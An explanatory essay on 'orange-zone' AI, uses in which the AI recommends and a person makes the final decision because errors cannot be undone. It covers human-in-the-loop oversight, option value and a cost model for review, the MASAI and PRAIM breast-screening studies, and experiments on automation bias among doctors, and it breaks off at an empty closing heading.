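# Orange-zone AI: why a human makes the final decision when errors cannot be undone

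## What the orange zone is and why irreversible harm changes who should decide

Orange-zone AI means uses of artificial intelligence whose errors can cause serious or irreversible harm, so the AI may recommend but a person must decide. The name comes from sorting uses of AI by traffic-light colour. Green uses, such as spam filters, run automatically. Red uses are those that a law or an organisation bans. Orange uses fall in between. If a hospital puts scan-reading software in the orange zone, the software can flag a suspected tumour, but a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back.

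In the orange-zone rule, a recommendation is an AI output that has no effect until a person adopts it. The final decision is the act that puts an outcome into effect in a particular case, such as signing the prescription, opening the valve, or deleting the file. The rule reserves that act for a person, no matter how much of the earlier work the AI has done.

### The colours have no fixed meaning

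Orange is a convenient label with no standing in law or technical standards, and published schemes use colours in different ways. Stackpole's *A framework for assessing AI risk* describes a red, yellow and green scheme that the lawyer Dominique Shelton Leipzig built from draft legislation around the world. Her red list has 15 prohibited uses, including continuous surveillance of public spaces and social scoring. Yellow covers nearly 140 high-risk uses, including hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Green includes product recommendations and video games. Her yellow category is looser than the orange rule because it calls on people to correct the model when testing shows that it has gone wrong, but does not require anyone to approve each case.

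The meaning of "red" varies even more between sources. In BetaNews' *Working with AI*, Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty, uses red for technology that people neither fully understand nor control. He wants to keep it inside a larger system with human oversight, not ban it. Modern Architecture's *The Human Escalation Boundary*, a short guide for businesses, has an amber zone that matches orange almost exactly (AI may recommend, a human validates), followed by a red zone where a human must own the task. So a manager who hears that a use is "red" may need to ask whether it is banned or allowed only with a person in charge.

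The schemes differ on medical diagnosis. *Clinical Risk Categories for AI Use*, a guide for doctors, puts differential diagnosis lists (the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms) in a medium-risk yellow zone, where doctors must verify everything clinical. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a method for testing language models for bias, puts medical decision support in the highest of its three tiers because biased outputs there can do irreversible harm. A biased result in that tier counts three times as much as one from a general chatbot. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers involve subjective judgement. For example, they rank translation as moderate but would rank it as severe in a hospital.

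The Australian government's *Classification system for AI use* sorts AI by type of activity rather than by colour. It lists medical image analysis under image processing. A separate category covers both AI that makes decisions about someone's rights or interests and AI that "substantially and directly" informs such decisions. Agencies can select both categories for the same tool. But the categories alone don't show whether a person makes the decision, which is the one thing the orange rule depends on.

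"Diagnosis" names a whole field, and the risk depends on what the system does within it, so a colour makes sense only for a particular action in a particular setting. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026) separates how independently a system acts from how much its action matters. An AI may act with the same independence when it writes a summary for office use and when it writes an explanation of a trial for people deciding whether to join, but a mistake in the explanation could lead someone to accept a risk they had not understood.

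### In the loop, on the loop and fully automated

Orange uses need a human in the loop, which means a person must approve or carry out each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In fully automated use, the output takes effect without a person reviewing that case.

Writers on oversight draw these lines in slightly different places. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches a human in the loop to medium and high risks, and a human on the loop to low ones. In its in-the-loop example, retinal screening for diabetic eye disease, it recommends that a physician review the AI's findings against the patient's own account and a physical examination to avoid false positives. Its on-the-loop example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials and passes the ones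 it cannot handle to staff. The paper also uses a third term, human in command, for ultimate authority over what a system is for and whether it may run. A hospital board, for example, can have that authority without seeing individual patients' results.

Warner prefers "over the loop". His example is Faculty's software for detecting and removing terrorist propaganda, which he credits with 94 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent. People set its rules and audit its performance, but nobody intervenes in real time. By the definitions above, this is fully automated use.

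Research on cockpits and control rooms offers finer distinctions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can vary between stages of a single system. Cancer screening software, for example, might capture and sharpen the image and mark suspicious areas without help, but only suggest whether to recall the patient. Although the first two stages are highly automated, the system can still satisfy the orange rule because a person controls the last two.

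An older ten-point scale, which Sheridan developed with William Verplank in the 1970s, covers the choice of action. The orange rule applies in the middle of that scale. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. At level seven, it acts and informs the person afterwards. Levels five and six can look alike on a screen, with the same proposal and the same two buttons, but if the operator is away answering the phone, only the level-six system acts. A veto window therefore puts a human on the loop, which is less than an orange use requires.

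Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it. According to slides from NASA, later research in the same line found that more automation brings greater benefits when it works correctly and greater problems when it fails. The slides present transparency, which helps people keep track of the situation, as a way to reduce those problems.

### Where advice becomes action in medicine

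Medical software has also begun to move from offering advice to preparing orders and starting tasks. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, proposes five levels for this progression. The example in the table, a patient taking a blood thinner, is invented.

| Level | Name given by Liu and Liu | What the software might do | Who releases the action |
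|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show that the patient's kidney function has fallen | The doctor, who works out what to do |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggest a lower dose | The doctor, who writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fill in the order for a lower dose and hold it | The doctor, who approves that order |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Lower the dose itself, within set limits | The software |
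| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the dose over months and adapt its approach | The software |

Up to A2, a person makes the final decision. At A2, unlike A1, the software produces an order that can be executed as soon as a person releases it. At A3, a person no longer has to approve each case. Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary, and the orange zone ends there. If a person is watching the system at A3, they are still on the loop; otherwise, the use is fully automated.

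The step from A1 to A2 still deserves some suspicion, because a doctor has to think about the drug, the dose and the patient to write an order, but can approve a finished one with a click without considering these. Liu and Liu require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, which rules out approving a morning's worth of orders all at once.

The article proposes assigning a level to each task and action within a workflow, so the same product could be at A1 for prescribing and A3 for sending appointment reminders. Under this proposal, A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and reaching the top of the scale is not a goal. Nobody has yet shown that different hospitals would classify the same software in the same way.

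Other medical papers draw a similar line. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) places the shift from advice to delegated execution at Level 3. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) sorts kidney-care actions into those that software may take automatically, such as watching laboratory values and spotting missing tests, those that a clinician must confirm, and those that the software must escalate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) adds that human oversight matters most before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and much less as a nominal review at the end.

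### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can repair after finding the error, or that people can repair only by giving up nearly as much as was lost. A surgeon who removes the healthy kidney cannot put it back. In other cases, whether the harm can be undone depends on the circumstances. Deleting a company's customer database is a catastrophe if there is no backup, but otherwise staff may be able to restore it in an afternoon. It also matters how soon someone finds the error. If a second scan reveals a missed tumour after a month, the delay may do little damage, but after two years the disease may be beyond treatment.

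Reversibility is a matter of degree. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* measures it by how far an action's effects would fade on their own and how far people could undo them if they tried.

Irreversibility affects who should decide because it limits when people can deal with an error. People can prevent a reversible error before the action or correct it afterwards, so they can let the system run, watch for complaints and put things right. They cannot correct an irreversible error, so all the protection has to come before the action takes effect.

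The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) formalized this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which studies activities whose environmental costs nobody can know in advance. They showed that in certain important cases the uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy would usually restrict the activity to some extent. The standard illustration is a forest that its owner can clear for farming or keep. Because clearing is permanent, the owner will still have both choices next year only if the forest is kept this year.

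Some invented numbers show the effect. Clearing the forest now brings a first harvest worth 20 and later harvests worth 80, for a total of 100. Keeping it is equally likely to be worth 180 or nothing, so 90 on average, and the owner will know which by next year. If she had to decide today, she would clear it, because 100 is more than 90. If she can wait a year, she will keep the forest if it proves valuable, which gives her 180, or clear it if it proves worthless, which gives her 80 because she has missed the first harvest. Waiting is therefore worth 130 on average, 30 more than clearing now.

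Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in a form that reduces to one line. Write K for next year's value of keeping the forest, C for next year's value of clearing it, and E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true:

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

The first term is the result of learning the facts before choosing, and the second is the result of choosing now, based on averages. In the example they are 130 and 90, so the option is worth 40 to an owner who has not yet cleared the land. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who learns the facts first can still make the choice she would have made without them. The argument does not require her to dislike risk, since she is only comparing averages.

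In an orange use, handing the AI's recommendation to a person is like waiting before clearing the forest. The comparison is loose, because a reviewer has to look for new information and can't just let a year pass. But Fisher's conditions still apply, and they are hard to meet. Waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something from it and is still free to choose. A doctor who asks the patient about allergies and finds one missing from the record has learned something. A clerk who sees the software's risk score again, with two hundred more files to clear before lunch, has probably learned nothing, and in that case the pause delays the decision without making it safer.

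Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses climate policy as an example. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait for better science, but warming continues in the meantime and some of its damage is permanent. Similarly, a stroke patient loses brain tissue while the hospital looks for someone to approve a scan result. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that human review can slow decisions in emergencies. The size of the option value is also uncertain. The OECD cites work on forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

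### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. It compares what a human review saves with what it costs, on average, for one case:

- e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong.
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- L is the loss from each error that takes effect.
- w is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.
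- M is the loss from each wrong overturning.
- c is the cost of one review, in staff time and delay.

The review pays when

e·d·L > (1 − e)·w·M + c

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm the reviewer causes by rejecting good advice, plus the resources spent on review. People who argue for human review often leave out the harm from rejecting good advice, though a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis can hurt a patient just as a software error can.

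Suppose the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the reviewer wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct outputs, and each review costs 20. These and the other numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | d | L | M | Review saves | Review costs | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss, attentive reviewer | 50% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 118 | Yes |
| Irreversible loss, inattentive reviewer | 5% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 118 | No |
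| Reversible loss, attentive reviewer | 50% | 500 | 500 | 5 | about 25 | No |

When a loss is irreversible, an attentive reviewer saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 1,000 per case. The review costs 0.98 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 98 in wrongly rejected advice and 20 in time. The savings are more than eight times the cost, which strongly favors a human decision. When losses are reversible and small, the same review prevents only 5 in losses and costs about 25. Letting the system run and correcting its mistakes as they surface then costs less, which is the reasoning behind the green zone.

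In the middle row the stakes are as high as in the first, but the reviewer catches only 5 percent of the errors, and the review is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, the reviewer has to catch about 6 percent to justify the review. That threshold is low because L is so large, but high stakes alone don't ensure that a reviewer will meet it.

Review by the attentive reviewer in the first row also stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate drops below about 0.24 percent, or one case in 420. Delay can also outweigh the benefit of review. If waiting for the reviewer caused a loss of 100,000 to one patient in a hundred, that would add an average loss of 1,000 to each review, and even the attentive reviewer would do more harm than good.

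An obvious weakness of the calculation is that it treats d as fixed. A reviewer who sees an error twice a day may stay more alert than one who sees an error every few months, so improving the AI could lower both e and d.

### Other reasons for the rule, and what critics say

Average error rates per case also don't show how errors cluster. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, but a model that misreads images from one type of scanner will misread them in every hospital that uses both. A person who reviews each case before the decision takes effect has some chance of spotting the pattern before it has affected thousands of patients.

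People also know things that are missing from the data. A patient may live alone, or care more about staying alert than about living longer, without this being in the record. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but they want clinicians to remain accountable for treatment decisions. Someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, and in their view AI cannot do this however accurate it becomes. This need for accountability differs from the other reasons because better software would not weaken it, and the calculation above does not include it.

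The most damaging objection is that people are bad at overseeing AI. Experiments with doctors have found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. This bias pushes d towards the middle row of the table. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies ask of them, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. Green would rely on institutions instead of individual reviewers. Defenders of the rule can reply that it calls for meaningful review, in which someone with the information, time and authority to reject the specific output examines it before it takes effect. That is a fair reply, but meaningful review makes the rule much more expensive to follow.

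Critics also say that the AI may sometimes do better alone. Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that AI act by itself on a defined subset of patients and only support the clinician on the others. They expect this to perform better overall than existing ways of pairing people with AI, and possibly to save clinicians' time. A common version is deferral, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Deferral breaks the orange rule for the confident cases, but the calculation shows why that might be right. If the AI were wrong in only one of every thousand such cases, review would save 50 and cost about 120, even with an irreversible loss of 100,000 and an attentive reviewer. The argument for deferral therefore depends on whether the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

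## Breast cancer screening: AI sorts the scans and radiologists decide

Almost all the women who attend breast cancer screening are healthy, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. Many countries are also short of radiologists. Several European programmes now use AI for part of this work. In the design with the strongest evidence, AI determines how many radiologists read each scan, and a radiologist decides whether the woman needs further tests.

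### Double reading, recall and the errors that last

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). In Norway neither radiologist knows the other's conclusion, while in the Skåne region of Sweden the second can see the first's assessment. When they disagree, or both see something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*. Each woman is either given the all-clear or recalled, meaning she is invited back for further tests such as an ultrasound or a biopsy (the removal of a small piece of tissue).

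The second reading adds little. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which a second reading found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300.

A missed cancer is the error that most clearly belongs in the orange zone, because the woman's next screening may be two years away and the tumour can spread in the meantime. A false alarm brings worry, more tests and sometimes an unnecessary biopsy, but most of this passes. Overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have troubled the woman, is worse than a false alarm. She may have irreversible surgery, and nobody can tell afterwards that she didn't need it.

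Screening programmes measure missed cancers mainly by counting interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. They make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Many do not result from a mistake, because some tumours grow quickly after the scan and others don't show on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the scans from 119 Swiss interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in only 37.

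Sensitivity and specificity measure how well screening works. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their scans, to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

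In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of scans would fall at each whole number. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the software failed to produce a score, the scan went to ordinary double reading.

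The radiologist saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots on the image, but the radiologist was supposed to read the image before switching the marks on. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her or took the case to a consensus meeting with a colleague. No woman could be cleared or recalled on her score alone, but radiologists were instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

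A radiologist was therefore involved in every decision to recall a woman or give her the all-clear. The only decision the AI made alone was whether a second radiologist would read the scan. Among the first 80,000 women, it sent 92 percent of the scans in the AI group to a single radiologist. Describing MASAI as AI plus human oversight leaves out that the AI replaced one of two human checks for most women in that group.

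The designers also wanted the AI to influence the remaining reader. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to look harder when they knew it was high-risk. Laboratory experiments in which wrong AI advice misled radiologists suggest that this is risky. If the AI wrongly scores a scan as low-risk, the woman loses the second reader and the first reader is less suspicious.

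### What MASAI found

The table combines figures from two reports on the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, contains the full results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues) is the 2025 report.

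| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings and had almost the same number of false alarms. Its rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance that the new method would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, so it narrowly passed. The trial is stronger evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most scans than that it prevents interval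 cancers.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to overinterpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but judging by the published rates, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have started with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were presumably tumours that the next screening would have caught at a later stage, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may have been overdiagnosed, which would raise the sensitivity figure just as much.

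The pathology results are fairly reassuring on this point. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and that the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue, and the lowest-grade form, which is the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

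### Where the radiologist's decision mattered

Radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women whose scans the AI rated most suspicious. Among the first 80,000 women, the software put 490 in its extra-high-risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have brought another 301 women back for tests and increased recalls in the AI group by about a third. Some of those 301 may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed. But radiologists recalled a similar share of the extra-high-risk group in the full trial, 38.9 percent, and Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should make the final decision on recall.

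Lång and colleagues also argue that automation bias did no visible harm, since false alarms did not rise. But a radiologist who trusts the software too much may also overlook a tumour in a scan with a score of 3, and that error would not show up in the false-alarm rate. It would show up in the number of interval cancers, which did not increase, and that is somewhat reassuring. Lång and colleagues warn, however, that good trial results could make radiologists rely on the AI too much over time.

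MASAI had no arm in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary. It also had no arm with one radiologist and no AI, which would have helped separate the effect of the software from the effect of removing a reader. The trial tested one way of combining AI and radiologists, with one AI system and one make of scanner. The radiologists who read the scans all worked at a single unit, and most were experienced.

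### The German study and its self-selected readers

The PRAIM study covered far more women in more varied settings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, with 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the AI system.

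In German screening, two radiologists still read each scan. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of those to be clear, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the assessment or reject the alert. The order matters because the radiologist had already formed an opinion before seeing the alert. The alert appeared for 2,233 scans, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts also marked cancers.

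After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent. Recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but the difference could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, compared with less than a third in MASAI, which makes overdiagnosis a larger worry.

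PRAIM provides weaker evidence than its size suggests because it was observational. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. The comparison group therefore had more suspicious scans, and more cancers to find, than if scans had been assigned at random.

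Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it, giving most weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, so the adjustment more than doubled the gap. They tested it in several ways, including an analysis with a sham intervention, which showed almost no effect, as it should. But an adjustment can only correct for differences that researchers have measured, whereas random assignment also balances unmeasured ones, on average. PRAIM had also not yet reported interval cancers, so it could not give a sensitivity figure that counts them. It is best read as support for MASAI from a more varied setting.

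### Should AI clear low-risk scans alone?

The next step would be to let the AI clear the lowest-risk scans without a radiologist. Screening would be fully automated for those women, and the overall system would be a form of deferral, since people would still read the other scans. The scores of the first 80,000 women in MASAI show why this is tempting. The last column assumes, as Lång and colleagues did, that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour.

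| AI risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | about half an hour |

Reviewing a scan that scores 1 to 7 catches an error about once in 5,000 times. If a review costs 20, as in the invented example from the earlier cost calculation, the loss from a missed cancer has to exceed about 100,000 for the review to be worthwhile, even without counting false alarms. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an older simulation with similar results. Leaving the lowest-scoring 60 percent of scans unread would have missed none of the cancers found at screening, and leaving 80 percent unread would have missed 2.6 percent.

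False alarms strengthen the case for leaving normal-tagged scans unread. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues modelled the results if nobody had read those normal-tagged scans. In their model, reading work fell by 56.7 percent and recalls were 15 percent lower than with ordinary double reading, while cancer detection was still 16.7 percent higher. Supporters can also point to ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish study in which AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists. Its senior author, Fredrik Strand, said in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". But radiologists also read the scans in that study, and cases the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting.

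These figures probably make AI-only clearance look safer than it is, because they count only the cancers that radiologists found in low-risk scans, and the radiologists often knew that the AI had rated the scan low-risk. In PRAIM, they found one cancer per 7,700 normal-tagged scans in the AI group, but one per 4,300 in the comparison group. This difference is consistent with the tag making radiologists less careful, but it proves little because the numbers are small and the groups were not random. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading a normal-tagged scan, against 30 seconds for a scan with no tag or alert.

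A radiologist may also know something that the image doesn't show. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Software that analyses only the mammogram could not recall women on that basis. A programme could send every woman with symptoms to a radiologist, but it would have to set up that process before radiologists stopped reading the scans.

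Performance may not carry over from one programme to another either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, pooled studies of AI working alone. On average, the AI ranked a scan with cancer above a scan without it about 89 percent of the time, but in a new setting the figure could plausibly be from 73 to 96 percent. The review concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. Vara's product also had ten software updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models, so a programme that clears scans automatically would need to keep checking the system as it changes.

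Most of the large programmes and trials still have a person look at every scan. The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI since November 2021 to decide whether each scan gets one human reader or two, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* describes a British trial that is due to include 660,000 women at 30 centres. The trial compares ordinary double reading with using AI either to look for missed cancers after the human reading or to sort scans beforehand. Even scans that the AI rates as low-risk get one human reader.

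*AIMS Norway*, a page from the country's public health institute (FHI), describes two trials of AI-assisted screening. In the first, which aims to recruit about 140,000 women, radiologists do not see the AI's result until a consensus meeting. In the second, planned for about 40,000, they see it from the start. Comparing the trials may give some idea of whether hiding the result keeps radiologists more alert, although the trials also differ in region and in which scans only one radiologist reads.

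A study in Córdoba, Spain, left low-risk scans to AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, listed as completed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, had radiologists read only scans that Transpara scored above 7, with the aim of cutting their workload by more than half. The number of cancers found at screening cannot show whether such a design is safe, because that count misses any cancer in an unread scan. Researchers have to follow the women whom the AI cleared for about two years and count the interval cancers.

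## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

The orange rule protects patients only if the doctor who makes the final decision notices when the AI is wrong. Hospitals can seldom measure how often doctors notice, because AI errors are uncommon and a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Researchers have therefore run experiments on cases with known answers, often deliberately mixing wrong advice with correct advice. These experiments give a rough idea of the reviewer's catch rate, the share of AI errors that the reviewer stops (d in the earlier cost calculation).

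### False ratings on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known of these experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

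| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of wrong AI suggestions that the radiologists caught. The least experienced caught about one in five, and even the most experienced caught fewer than half. Some of these misses would have happened without the wrong advice, since the radiologists rated only about 80 percent of images correctly even when the suggestion was right.

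It is hard to tell whether the artificial setting raised or lowered the figures. No patient depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists less careful. But an AI wrong in 30 percent of cases should be easier to distrust than one wrong in 2 percent. Doctors in real practice may also have a legal reason to go along with the AI, because overruling it could make them more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

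Experience mattered in a smaller study too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for bulges in the blood vessels. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 23 percent of the scans normal, compared with 63 percent when they read the same scans without it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent normal either way. Each group made only 30 readings of these scans per condition, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could be due to chance.

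### Wrong diagnoses from language models

A language model can give fluent, confident reasons for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to such advice. Each of 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary medical resources or both. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

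About 70 percent of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored their diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9 percent in the clean-advice group and 73.3 percent in the flawed-advice group. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the clean-advice group and 76.1 percent in the flawed-advice group.

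Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the physicians given flawed advice were right in about 62 percent of the other three cases, where the flaws appeared. This is only a rough estimate of how often physicians catch bad advice, and it is probably too high, because some of those who avoided an error may never have read the advice.

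In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the catch rate more directly. They used errors that a language model made on its own rather than planted ones. Forty-six physicians, most of them experienced in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by an AI system called CORA and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

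Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases (65 percent) in which CORA was wrong. The citations seemed to matter a great deal. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when they saw no support for CORA's answer in the passages, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought at least one passage supported it. These groups are small, and the researchers did not randomize citation quality, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

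The 65 percent figure also leaves out cases in which the physician and CORA both started out wrong. The published counts imply that there were 44 of these and that no physician reached the right answer in any of them. Including these cases, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and physicians ended up right in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34 percent.

Physicians also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right. They added about twice as many errors as they prevented. Even leaving aside the physicians' time, such a review would reduce total harm only if an AI error that took effect did more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. Irreversible errors may well meet that condition. But if CORA had been wrong in only 2 percent of cases, and the physicians had treated its right and wrong answers as before, the AI error would have had to do about 15 times as much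 harm.

Rejected advice was also often right in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI recommendation, which differed from their own diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right in 96 percent of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's recommendation, but in only 32 percent of the cases where they rejected it. Professors of otology accepted the advice less often than junior doctors did, but they were still wrong more often than right when they rejected it.

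Other results are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of them. The pathologists may still have caught well under 90 percent of the AI's errors, because they may have been wrong on their own in some of the other 108 readings. MASAI also had a favourable result in real screening, where interval cancers did not increase when AI replaced most second readings.

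### How accurate advice can fail to help

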